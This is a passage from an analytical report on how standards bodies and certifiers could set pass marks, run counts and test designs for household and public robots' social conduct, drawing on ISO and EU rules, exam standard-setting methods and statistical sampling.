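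This problem does not rule out a numerical limit on conduct. Committees also had to choose a reference group for contact limits, and the Mainz experiment tested healthy adults. ISO warned in 2014 that some data in the machinery standards it cites might not suit elderly people and children, and said that later editions might include more complete figures for different groups. Standards bodies have published physical limits despite this weakness, and they could do the same for conduct if they stated whom the limit was meant to protect and tested those people.

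Lee's criticism applies best to hazards that arise between people and robots. The revision also covers matters that engineers have established ways to measure, such as noise, stability and braking. But measuring the loudness of the robot's announcement doesn't establish whether the announcement is appropriate. The reading will be the same whether the resident is on the phone or waiting to hear that her laundry is done.

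### Robots in public areas

The ISO 4448 series, on mobile robots in public areas, comes closer to covering social conduct than ISO 13482 does. Its overview, published in 2024, is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. A proposed part covers planning and legible movement, meaning movement that lets people tell early where a robot is going. Another part covers robot behavior on pathways. ISO abandoned a proposal for a part on social communication.

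ISO has only proposed the part on legible movement, so no robot can fail it yet. To be useful, the final version would have to specify who watches the robot, from where, and how soon they must guess its direction, because existing formulas for legibility do not match people's guesses well enough to replace human observers. The part on pathways may be easier to turn into tests, because an inspector can check without asking anyone's opinion whether a robot left room for a wheelchair or waited at a narrow point.

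The abandoned proposal leaves a gap in the series. A pedestrian who cannot tell what a robot will do may want a signal from it, but manufacturers are free to give the same light or sound different meanings. The abandonment is weak evidence that social communication cannot be standardised, because committees drop projects for many reasons, including a lack of volunteers or time.

South Korea has allowed certified outdoor robots to use pavements since November 2023. The certification tests include keeping to the permitted area and using pedestrian crossings, so a robot can fail for some kinds of behaviour around people. These requirements are closer to traffic rules than to courtesy, and a robot could meet all of them while following uncomfortably close behind someone.

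### Psychological stress in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to reduce the discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress of a machine's operator to the minimum possible. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must respond to people adequately and appropriately, whether in words or through gestures, facial expressions or body movement. It must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. Manufacturers must also take account of psychological stress when people share a space with a machine's moving parts.

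These are legal duties, so a machine could in principle fail on social conduct. Failure would be hard to prove, because the regulation doesn't specify how much stress is too much or how to measure it. "The minimum possible" also depends on what engineers can achieve. If every laundry robot on the market frightened people, a manufacturer might argue that its own robot frightened them as little as current technology allowed.

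The duties to reduce operators' stress and to tell them what the machine will do also do not cover most bystanders. The regulation defines operators as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A resident who sends the robot to fetch laundry would probably qualify, but a visiting neighbour would not. The clause on shared spaces is broader and may protect the neighbour. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a manufacturer would first need to establish whether the regulation covers its home robot.

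Manufacturers often use European standards to show that they comply with laws like the Machinery Regulation. Once the EU officially lists a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a product conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU lists the final version, its clause on mental stress could define in practice what the legal duty requires for many robots. If that clause sets no limit or test, manufacturers would largely have to judge for themselves whether their robots comply.

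### Humanoids

*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by an IEEE study group, proposes what future humanoid standards should cover. Its recommendations on human-robot interaction include behaviour that people can interpret and training for users. According to The Robot Report, more than 60 people took part over more than a year, led by Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International.

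On perceived safety, the group is concerned that people may misjudge a robot because of how it looks. A humanoid with a face and hands may seem to understand more than it does, so a resident might step in front of it expecting it to notice her. Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots* describes four remedies from an early version of the work: matching a robot's appearance to its abilities, agreeing on standard signals, designing for users with different abilities, and making all behaviour transparent and interruptible.

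The evidence behind these recommendations is thin, reportedly 50 survey responses and 12 interviews. Even if the 50 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. This evidence is enough to identify topics for a standard but far too little to set a limit. The advice on interruption is the easiest to turn into a requirement, because a tester could tell the robot to stop during each task and record whether it does, and how quickly.

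Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes a division of work among the standards bodies. ASTM, IEEE and the US standards institute NIST would define how to measure performance, and bodies such as ISO and the American National Standards Institute would set safety standards for behaviour. The proposal is about humanoids losing their balance, including how they should respond to unexpected human contact, but the same division would also suit social conduct. For example, ASTM could define how to measure the gap between a robot and a person, and ISO could then decide how large the gap has to be in a given encounter. The risk is that only the measurement standards get finished, which would give manufacturers another score without a pass mark.

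Other humanoid projects, and the North American standard UL 3300, do not fill this gap yet.

| Standard or scheme | Subject | Is any social conduct pass-fail? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 3300 | Safety of service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | No, its tests concern hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need power to keep their balance | Not yet, since publication is planned for about May 2028 |
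| China's humanoid standard system | A national framework for standards on humanoids and other AI-controlled robots | Not in the framework itself, which organises standards |
| South Korea's pilot certification of humanoids | Safety, within a wider project that also assesses usability | No published criterion yet |

ISO 25785-1 addresses the danger that a two-legged robot will fall when it loses power. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and defining its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482, the service-robot standard. Since ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots, ISO 13482 would still be the main standard for a humanoid in a family's home.

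China's industry ministry presented its standards framework on 28 February 2026, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. Such a framework sets out which standards a country wants and how they fit together. A robot could fail only an individual standard, and only once that standard contains a requirement and a test.

*LG Electronics and Korean Robot Institute Strengthen Humanoid Quality* (Hwang, 2026) reports that LG agreed in November 2026 to help the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement build a system for assessing the safety and usability of humanoids. LG also plans to put its CLOiD robot through a pilot safety certification. Usability normally means how easily people can operate a product, so a robot could do well on it and still crowd a visitor who never gives it a command. The institute could address this by adding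 a bystander to some of the tests while the system is still being developed.

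## Setting a pass mark on a graded score

Suppose a standards committee agreed on a set of encounters, added a bystander and scored each robot's conduct from 0 to 1. It would still have to decide whether 0.7 is good enough. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) explains how exam designers deal with the same problem, using Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose. For the laundry robot, it might be that a resident can walk down her hallway without feeling alarmed or having to stop or squeeze past the robot. The passing score is the number that represents this level on the scale.

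A certifier can pass a robot that behaves badly or fail one that behaves well. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, calls the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. Raising the pass mark reduces the consumer's risk but increases the producer's, and only a more accurate test can reduce both.

If the laundry robot wrongly passes, it may crowd a resident for years. If it wrongly fails, the manufacturer loses sales, and someone who can't carry a laundry basket loses useful help. Measurement can show how often each error happens, but people have to decide how much each one matters. *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* therefore calls choosing a standard "a policy decision, not a calculation" (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018).

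In 1978, Glass went further, calling standards either blatantly arbitrary or based on arbitrary assumptions. Fabrey and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a pass mark correct, but reply that it isn't capricious if the people who set it had a rational basis for their judgements. Several methods are meant to provide that basis.

### Imagining a barely acceptable robot

The most common method for professional exams comes from a footnote that William Angoff wrote in 1971. For the laundry robot, it would work like this:

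1. A panel agrees on a description of a robot whose conduct is only just acceptable.
2. For each item on the test, every member estimates how often such a robot would succeed.
3. The members compare their estimates, discuss the differences and revise them.
4. The average of the final estimates becomes the recommended pass mark.

Here are invented estimates from three panel members for the hallway test.

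| In how many of 100 runs would it... | Resident | Visitor | Tester | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give way before she has to stop? | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| let her tell early where it will wait? | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| leave as much room as the hallway allows? | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| stay quiet while she is on the phone? | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| move on promptly once she has passed? | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
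| Overall | 70 | 80 | 66 | 72 |

The panel would recommend a pass mark of 72 per cent, although its members' own marks range from 66 to 80. Discussion usually narrows such differences. In an example from Cizek with 13 judges and ten exam questions, the judges' marks ranged from 57 to 82 per cent in the first round and from 63 to 79 in the second. The average rose only from 72.6 to 73.8. Closer agreement doesn't prove the mark is better, because discussion can push people further towards a view they already favoured. Having members record their estimates privately reduces this effect.

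The method needs a description of the encounters, a checklist and a panel that represents the people affected. It doesn't need scores from real robots, so a committee could use it before any laundry robots were on sale.

The weak point of the Angoff method is that judges must imagine a borderline candidate. A 1993 report for the US National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a clear idea of such a candidate and keep it in mind. Cizek notes that researchers had done little to test this explanation. The difficulty is probably greater with robots, because few residents have met a household robot, whereas an experienced nurse has worked with many new nurses. A tester could help by showing the panel recordings of good, bad and middling runs before anyone makes an estimate.

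Some exam boards also ask judges what failure rates they would tolerate, then use the answers to adjust the pass mark. Willem Hofstee proposed one such method in 1983. It can prevent absurd results, such as failing nearly every competent candidate, but it would be risky for a new product. If every laundry robot on the market crowded people, judges who expected some of them to pass would lower the mark.

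### Comparing acceptable and unacceptable runs

Judges may find it easier to assess something they have seen. In the contrasting groups method, people who know the candidates divide them into acceptable and unacceptable, and the tester compares the two groups' scores. For the laundry robot, participants could say after each hallway run whether they would accept that behaviour at home. The tester would then compare the accepted and rejected runs using scores from a separate panel or a learned metric.

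The results might look like this for 200 invented runs, half of them acceptable to the participants.

| Score | Acceptable runs | Unacceptable runs | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 2 | 55 | 4% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 59% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 35 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.8 or more | 35 | 1 | 97% |

A common pass mark is the score at which half the candidates are acceptable, which here is a little above 0.6. A certifier might reasonably want a higher proportion. Requiring 90 per cent, for example, would put the mark just under 0.8.

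Fabrey and colleagues report that exam boards rarely use this method, because they seldom have an independent way of knowing who is competent. Robot testers have an advantage, since they can ask the person who was in the hallway with the robot whether its behavior was acceptable. Someone else must give the scores, though, because a participant in a bad mood might both rate the robot low and reject it, and the two answers would then agree because of the mood.

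*Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* includes a question that would suit this purpose, with answers from 1 (reject the robot's behaviour) to 5 (accept it). Runs rated 1 or 2 could form one group and those rated 4 or 5 the other. Runs rated 3 could be used for the related borderline group method, which sets the pass mark at the median score of candidates who are only just acceptable. However, people also tend to choose the middle rating when they know too little about a case, so a 3 could mean "barely acceptable" or "I couldn't really tell".

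### Choosing from a curve of true and false alarms

The same 200 runs can show how the balance between the two errors changes with the pass mark. If a failing score counts as an alarm, the alarm is true when participants found the run unacceptable and false when they found it acceptable.

| Pass mark | True alarms (bad runs that fail) | False alarms (good runs that fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 2% |
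| 0.6 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 65% |

Plotting the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the score were no better than guessing, the two rates would be equal. One way to choose the pass mark is to pick the point where the gap between them is largest, which here is 0.6, with a gap of 70 percentage points.

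That choice treats the two errors as equally bad. If passing a bad run is five times as harmful as failing a good one, the total penalty for the 200 runs is 110 at a mark of 0.6 (20 bad runs passed × 5, plus 10 good runs failed) and 60 at 0.7, so the certifier should choose 0.7.

The best mark also depends on how common bad behaviour is. If only one run in ten were bad, as might happen with a mature product, false alarms would affect many more runs. With the same penalties, 0.6 would again be better than 0.7. About 2 per cent of the runs that passed at 0.6 would be bad, compared with 18 per cent when half of all runs were bad. OIML similarly says that the risk of a wrong decision depends on what a factory produces as well as on how accurately inspectors measure it.

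To use this method, a certifier would need hundreds of runs with independent judgements, a realistic estimate of how often robots misbehave, and an agreed penalty for each error. This would give a pass mark for a single run, but the certifier would still have to decide how many runs must reach it.

### No worse than a person

A certifier could avoid a fixed pass mark by comparing the robot with a person doing the same job. Medical researchers use this approach in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. For the laundry robot, 30 participants could each meet the robot and a person carrying a basket down the same hallway, with half meeting the robot first.

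Suppose the person averages 0.82 for consideration and the robot 0.78, a difference of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.03. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that the robot's true disadvantage is at most 0.04 + 1.64 × 0.03, or about 0.09. The robot therefore passes if the margin is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.05.

The confidence limit prevents a manufacturer from benefiting from a tiny study. With only five participants, the tester might find no statistically significant difference between the person and the robot, but the robot would still fail because its disadvantage could be large.

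This method also allows for the difficulty of the setting. A mark of 0.8 might be unreasonable in a hallway 1.2 metres wide if even a considerate person gets only 0.75 there. But the certifier has to decide which person to use, since a professional carer would be a stricter comparison than a teenager in a hurry. Participants can also see which one is the robot, and they may forgive a late swerve from a person who smiles and apologises but not the same swerve from the robot. The certifier must justify the margin too, for example with evidence that people hardly notice a difference of 0.05, and set it before seeing the results.

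### Thresholds that robot researchers have used

No one appears to have published a pass mark for a household robot's social conduct derived by one of these methods, although a company may have set one privately.

A few researchers have set simpler pass marks. *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) counts a trial in which a person gestures to an approaching robot as a success if the robot reacts to the gesture. Participants also answer a questionnaire about whether the robot kept a comfortable distance and paid attention to them, but their answers don't affect the success rate. A robot could react by stopping uncomfortably close and still succeed. Kim and colleagues also used a simple pass mark when they required 5 out of 7 for emotional support.

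These rules are useful for research because anyone can apply them consistently. A certifier would also need evidence that people accept the robots that pass and object to those that fail.

### Averages, minimums and critical failures

Every pass mark also needs a rule for combining scores. Suppose the laundry robot makes 20 trips down the hallway and scores 0.94 on 19 of them. On the other trip, it stops in front of a resident with a walking frame and stays there, so she has to shuffle backwards to the bedroom. That trip scores 0.14. The robot's mean score is still 0.9, which would pass at any of the marks considered so far.

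Averaging lets good behaviour in one place make up for bad behaviour in another. This is reasonable for small faults, such as a slightly slow start on one run and a slightly wide turn on the next, but not for bad behaviour towards the resident with the frame, who gains nothing when the robot behaves well around other people.

The same problem arises when a tester averages across qualities. A robot that scores 0.95 for comfort, 0.95 for legibility and 0.50 for consideration has a mean of 0.8, but it would fail a test that required at least 0.6 on each quality.

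However, minimums also make it harder for good robots to pass. If a good robot has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each of five minimums, and the chances are independent, it has a 77 per cent chance of reaching all five. With ten minimums, this falls to 60 per cent. A certifier should therefore use few minimums, set each one below the overall pass mark, and still require the average to reach that mark.

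Some acts are serious enough that no score should make up for them. In the British driving test, a candidate passes with up to 15 driving faults but fails with a single serious or dangerous one (*Driving test faults and your result*). The last column below applies the same categories to the laundry robot.

| Fault | Meaning in the driving test | Laundry robot |
|---|---|---|
| Driving fault | Not potentially dangerous | It hesitates in the middle of the hallway, then gives way |
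| Serious fault | Potentially dangerous | It blocks a resident with a walking frame, who has to back up |
| Dangerous fault | Actual danger to people or property | It pushes against her frame |

The robot with a mean of 0.9 would fail under this rule. Backing up with a walking frame could lead to a fall, even though this resident stayed on her feet.

Two other features of the driving test would be useful. Examiners can treat a minor fault as potentially dangerous if the candidate keeps making it, according to *Guide to assessment and marking*. Under a similar rule, a robot could fail for hesitating in the hallway on every trip, though it would lose little for hesitating once. The test result also shows when the examiner had to give an instruction or take control to avoid an incident, as *Car driving test* explains. A robot tester should likewise record when the monitor presses the stop button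 or a participant jumps out of the way, since a run could otherwise look harmless only because a person prevented an accident.

Critical failures need definitions that testers can apply consistently. "Blocks a resident" could mean that she has to back up, or that she has no way past for more than ten seconds. The tester should check the recording before failing the robot, in case a participant deliberately stood in its way. The list of critical failures should cover only acts that could injure, trap or seriously frighten someone, because a long list would cause the same trouble as a long list of minimums.

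### Guard bands

A robot's measured score will differ somewhat from the score it deserves. If the lowest acceptable score is 0.5 and the robot measures exactly 0.5, there is about an even chance that its true score is too low. Certifiers can reduce this risk with a guard band, a margin between the lowest acceptable true score and the lowest measured score that passes. For a minimum requirement, the formulas in OIML's guide give:

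A = T + z × u

T is the lowest acceptable true score, and A is the pass mark for the measured score. The standard uncertainty, u, is the typical size of the measurement error. The multiplier z is 1.28 if the certifier wants 90 per cent confidence, 1.64 for 95 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. These values assume that errors follow a normal distribution and that the certifier knew little about the robot before the test.

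A guard band can also protect the party being tested. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 kilometres per hour and a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least 107. A regulator might use the same reasoning before ordering a manufacturer to withdraw a robot that people already own. The robot could then need to score well above 0.5 to be certified, and lose its certificate only if it later scored well below 0.5. A result in between could lead to another test.

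The guide's method is for a single quantity with an essentially unique true value, and it assumes that testers have already corrected any known bias. The gap between a robot and a wall is such a quantity. A robot's considerateness is one only if the certifier specifies whose opinion counts, because two residents can honestly disagree about the same run.

### A pass mark for SN26

The SN26 metric was trained on people's ratings of robot trajectories. Raters used a slider on which 0.5 meant "fair", so 0.5 is a natural value for the pass mark T, although nobody has shown that people would accept "fair" behaviour at home.

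*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* reports two mean squared errors, and their square roots can serve as u.

| SN26 compared with | Mean squared error | u | Mark for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's score for a test trajectory | 0.0457 | 0.21 | 0.5 + 1.64 × 0.21 ≈ 0.85 |
| The average score for a control question | 0.0053 | 0.07 | 0.5 + 1.64 × 0.07 ≈ 0.62 |

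If errors are normal and unbiased, a run needs a predicted score of about 0.85 for 95 per cent confidence that a single rater would give it at least 0.5 ("fair"). It needs only about 0.62 for the same confidence that the raters' average would be at least 0.5. The two marks differ mostly because raters disagree with one another. By this arithmetic, nearly three in ten individual ratings of a run predicted at 0.62 would fall below 0.5.

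The mark of 0.85 rests on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which can't be quite right. With a predicted score of 0.85 and normal errors of this size, about a quarter of people's scores would be above 1, where the slider ends. The real errors must therefore be lopsided near the top of the scale, so the chance of a score below 0.5 could be higher or lower than 5 per cent. It would be better to collect many runs with predictions near 0.85 and count how many people scored them below 0.5.

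The 0.62 mark has less evidence behind it because it comes from only 15 control questions and the researchers chose the raters partly for their agreement on those questions.

Neither mark allows for bias in an unfamiliar setting, such as a hallway much narrower than the rooms in SN26's training data. If SN26 scored runs there 0.1 too high, the chance that a run at the 0.85 mark deserved less than 0.5 would rise from 5 to about 12 per cent. At the 0.62 mark, it would rise to about 39 per cent. A narrow guard band is safe only if the metric has little bias, which a certifier would have to check with ratings of runs in real hallways.

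Both marks also apply to one run. A robot could reach 0.85 on one trip and block someone on the next.

### The average resident or the most sensitive one

Choosing between 0.62 and 0.85 partly means choosing whom to protect. A pass mark based on the average resident is easier to estimate and keeps fewer useful robots off the market. It also prevents one person who dislikes all robots from blocking a machine that everyone else in the building wants.

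Protecting the most sensitive person isn't a workable rule, because the lowest score tends to fall as the tester asks more people. If scores for one robot average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the lowest will typically be about 0.47 among ten people and 0.32 among a hundred, even if the robot behaves the same way in both tests.

A robot can pass on its average score and still harm the people who most need protection. Suppose 24 participants without walking aids give the laundry robot an average of 0.85, and six who use them give it 0.45. The overall average is 0.77, so the robot would meet a pass mark of 0.7. Someone with a walking frame may depend on the robot too much to switch it off. Her low score may also have a practical cause that the manufacturer can fix, such as the robot giving way too late for someone who walks slowly.

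A better rule is to require the robot to reach the pass mark in each group it affects differently, including people with walking aids, older residents and visitors. Six people in a group are too few to judge this, because if their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, their average would have a standard error of about 0.08. The tester would therefore need to make such a group a larger share of the participants than it is of the population.

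Exam designers have a precedent for treating groups separately. Richard Jaeger's method, as Cizek describes it, asks panels from every group with a legitimate interest to set a mark, takes each panel's median and recommends the lowest, which favours the candidate. If people with walking aids wanted 0.8, other residents 0.65 and the manufacturer's engineers 0.55, the pass mark would be 0.55. A certifier whose main concern is protecting residents should instead start from the highest median. It should first exclude panels with a commercial interest, because an established manufacturer might want a high mark to keep new competitors out.

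How far to go beyond the average should depend on the stakes. If a behaviour could trap someone or make them fall, it should be acceptable to nearly everyone in the most vulnerable group, and critical failures should count whatever the other participants think. Matters of taste, such as spoken announcements, don't need such a strict rule, and an adaptation test suits them better than any single mark.

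## How much testing a pass requires and what a fixed test misses

A certifier can use a pass mark and a list of critical failures to judge whether one run was acceptable, but still has to decide how many runs to require. A laundry robot that blocks the resident on one trip in 50 has about an 82 per cent chance of making ten trips without a fault, so ten clean runs are weak evidence of how it will behave over a month of use.

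### Counting clean runs

Call any unacceptable run a violation, and suppose the robot commits one on a share p of its runs. If the runs are independent, its chance of completing n of them without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot with a failure rate of exactly 5 per cent has a 5.1 per cent chance of completing 58 runs without a failure and a 4.8 per cent chance of completing 59. At 95 per cent confidence, 59 clean runs therefore support a claim that a robot's failure rate is below 5 per cent. A claim that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) also lists 59 and 299, for sampling contaminated sites.

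Demanding perfection is hard on good robots. One with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail the 59-run test about 45 per cent of the time. The tester can allow one violation, but then has to add the chance of exactly one and find the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With a 5 per cent limit, the test requires 93 runs, and the good robot's chance of passing rises from 55 to 76 per cent. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, applies the same method to a 10 per cent limit.

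| Limit on the violation rate | Runs needed with no violations | Runs needed with one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These figures apply to robots whose failure rate is far below the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers tests of learned control programs, points out that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the failure rate approaches the limit. A robot that committed violations on 4 per cent of its runs would need well over 1,000 runs to show that its rate was below 5 per cent.

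A test with 95 per cent confidence can also give a wrong result by chance. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) examines how nuclear engineers use the 59-run rule to find a value that should exceed 95 per cent of possible results. In 1,000 simulated sets of 59 runs, the highest value fell short of that level about 60 times, close to the 50 expected at 95 per cent confidence. The paper adds that the rule does not exclude rare breaches of a safety limit.

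Even a limit of 1 per cent is less strict than it sounds. At that rate, a robot that passes a resident 40 times a day would offend her about 12 times in a 30-day month, and at 5 per cent it would offend her twice a day. Twelve brief hesitations a month may be tolerable, but trapping her in the hallway that often is not. To support a claim of less than one violation a month, the robot would need about 3,600 runs without a violation. The faults that a certifier most wants to exclude are the hardest to rule out by testing because they should be very rare.

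### Published run counts

Social-navigation studies are usually much smaller than this. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) is one of the larger ones, with 480 trials, including 160 with each of its two main programs. The last column below shows the highest violation rate consistent with the number of runs, at 95 per cent confidence, if every run had been independent and free of violations.

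| Study | Runs with one program | Rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| *RESONATE*, one scenario | 5 | 45% |
| Pirk and colleagues, head-on meeting | 20 | 14% |
| *RESONATE*, all eight scenarios | 40 | 7% |
| *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* | 160 | 2% |

One of the eight controllers in *RESONATE* succeeded in all 40 of its runs, meaning it reached the goal each time without a collision. But participants gave it an average of only 2.25 out of 5 when it passed someone in a hallway, so its perfect record isn't evidence that it behaves appropriately around people.

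Researchers designed these studies to compare programs, not to decide whether one passes. Pirk and colleagues suggest that batches of up to 30 runs give meaningful results. That may be enough to estimate an average rating, but 30 runs without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of 9.5 per cent. Comparisons can also require many runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials of each program.

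In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, pairs of participants completed five trials in a session of up to 50 minutes. At that pace, 299 trials would take 60 sessions, 120 people and about 50 hours, which a manufacturer could probably afford for a new product. The 3,600 trials needed to support a claim of less than one violation a month would take about 600 hours.

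### From one hallway to many homes

Repeating the hallway test 299 times would show only how the robot behaves in that hallway. A program in *RESONATE* succeeded in all five runs when it passed a person in a corridor, but in only one of five at a narrow turn, where it kept stopping at the corner just as the pedestrian appeared.

Suppose the laundry robot traps people only in homes where a door opens into the hallway, and one home in ten has such a door. A tester who picks ten homes at random has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of these homes. Reaching 95 per cent takes 29 homes, however many runs the robot makes in each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robot hands, judging a claim about unfamiliar objects by how many objects the tester used rather than how many times the robot tried.

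Runs in the same home still add some information. Statisticians often approximate how much by dividing the total number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs in each home and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 runs in each of ten homes and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs are worth about 31 independent ones. The same problem affects people. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, each participant met a program five times in a row, so its 160 trials came from 32 people.

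To choose a better sample, the tester first has to define the conditions in which the robot should work. Developers of automated cars call these the operational design domain, which can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, but says tests should cover all the essential ones. For a household robot, the domain could have three parts.

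| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Layout | Hallway width, blind corners, doors that open into the hallway, clutter |
| Occupant | Adult, toddler, person with a walking frame, visitor, dog |
| Activity | Walking, carrying a tray, talking on the phone, sleeping |

Ten layouts, six occupants and six activities already give 360 combinations. The tester could draw combinations at random, in proportion to how often they occur in homes, and use the results to estimate the overall violation rate. Sampling this way would require data on how people use their homes, and it would miss some important cases. If toddlers accounted for 2 per cent of encounters, a random sample of 59 would have a 30 per cent chance of including none. The tester should therefore take a larger, separate sample of encounters with toddlers and report those results on their own.

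*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) explains that tests developers base on the software and its written requirements will miss any situation that neither mentions, such as overtaking an extra-wide vehicle. Tests for a household robot might similarly miss a resident dragging a mattress down the hallway. The paper proposes measuring how much of the range of external situations a set of tests covers.

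*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), which extends this kind of testing to legged robots, relies on the manufacturer to state where its robot should work. That is reasonable for a research robot, but for a home robot, a standard should set the minimum domain. Otherwise, a manufacturer could exclude children and clutter and pass an easier test.

Even a good sample of mock-up homes will differ from real ones. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives corrections for differences between test and real conditions. As a simple example, if the violation rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher in real homes than in the mock-ups, showing that it is below 5 per cent in real homes requires showing that it is below 3 per cent in the test. This raises the number of violation-free runs needed from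 59 to 99, and someone still has to justify the 2-point figure.

### Tuning to the test

Once a standard's scenarios are public, developers can adjust a robot until it passes them. Trepella and colleagues tuned their controllers separately for each scenario. This made sense in an experiment that needed a range of behaviour, but a certifier should not allow it, because a robot at home won't be told which scenario it is in.

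Robots that handle objects can score well on a fixed test and much worse when conditions change. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports a success rate of 98.1 per cent on LIBERO, a public set of simulated tasks. The same system scored 73.0 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the camera angle, lighting and the robot's starting position. When the starting position changed, it scored 48.2 per cent. A buyer who saw only the LIBERO score would have overestimated how well the system handles such changes. The changed tasks may also be harder, so the drop does not prove that anyone deliberately tuned the system to LIBERO.

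The usual answer is to vary the scenarios or keep them hidden. Publishing a fixed set of variations only delays the problem, because developers can train for those too. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports results both for systems trained on LIBERO-Plus's own training set and for systems that had not seen it. A certifier would do better to publish the rules for generating scenarios and draw new scenarios for each test. On a small scale, *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* drew ten scenarios at random from 120 kept out of training.

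Outsiders cannot check hidden tests for errors. *La-JEPA* (2026) found that the released LIBERO-Plus software had added stray text to the instructions in 8,493 of its 10,030 variants. Correcting the instructions raised one system's score by 19.3 percentage points but changed some others by no more than 1.4, so the error also distorted comparisons between systems. Researchers could find the error because the software was public. A certifier that uses secret scenarios should let an independent auditor inspect them beforehand and should publish them after use.

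A test that varies the scenery can still miss whether a robot recovers from its own mistakes, which *RoboRecover* (2026) tests. Of four systems, the one with the lowest LIBERO-Plus score had the second-highest recovery rate. In the hallway, a tester should include what happens after a first mistake, such as the robot and the resident both stepping to the same side.

Tuning a robot to the test can be useful. A developer who improves the robot's behaviour in narrow hallways because the test includes them has done what the certifier wanted, as long as the improvement carries over to hallways the developer has not seen.

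### Software updates

A certificate applies to the version of the robot that the laboratory tested. If the manufacturer changes the navigation software a month later, residents may be living with a version that nobody has tested. Repeating the full test after every update would be slow and could discourage manufacturers from fixing faults.

Retesting rules can reduce the amount of testing needed after an update. Francis and colleagues note that social-navigation scenarios can serve as regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. An update that only adds a language to the menu might need only a quick check, whereas a new navigation program would need new trials with people. Updates to learned software are harder to judge, because a small change in training can alter behaviour in unexpected situations. The certifier should therefore base the amount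 of retesting on how much the robot's behaviour changes, not on the manufacturer's description of the update. Running the old and new versions through the same simulated scenes would give a first estimate of that change.

Simulation can replace only some of the real trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that combines paired real and simulated results. It needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when the two sets of results agree closely, but no fewer when they are almost unrelated.

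The certifier also has to prevent gradual decline across updates. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposed test for robot arms, sets some limits relative to a baseline, such as allowing at most 1.2 times the baseline rate of missed grasps. If a certifier adopted such a rule for violations and compared each update with the one before, the violation rate could grow to almost 2.5 times its original level in five updates. The certifier should therefore compare every version with the one that originally passed.

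Frequent updates also give a manufacturer more chances to pass by luck. A robot with a violation rate of 5 per cent has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing the 59-run test in one attempt, but about a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The certifier should record failed attempts and require more runs after each one.

### Robots that adapt to a household

A deeper objection to a fixed test is that a robot that learns from its household can change its behaviour without any update from the manufacturer. After six months in neighbouring homes, two robots of the same model may both behave differently from the one tested in the laboratory, with one waiting at every doorway and the other squeezing past people because nobody has complained.

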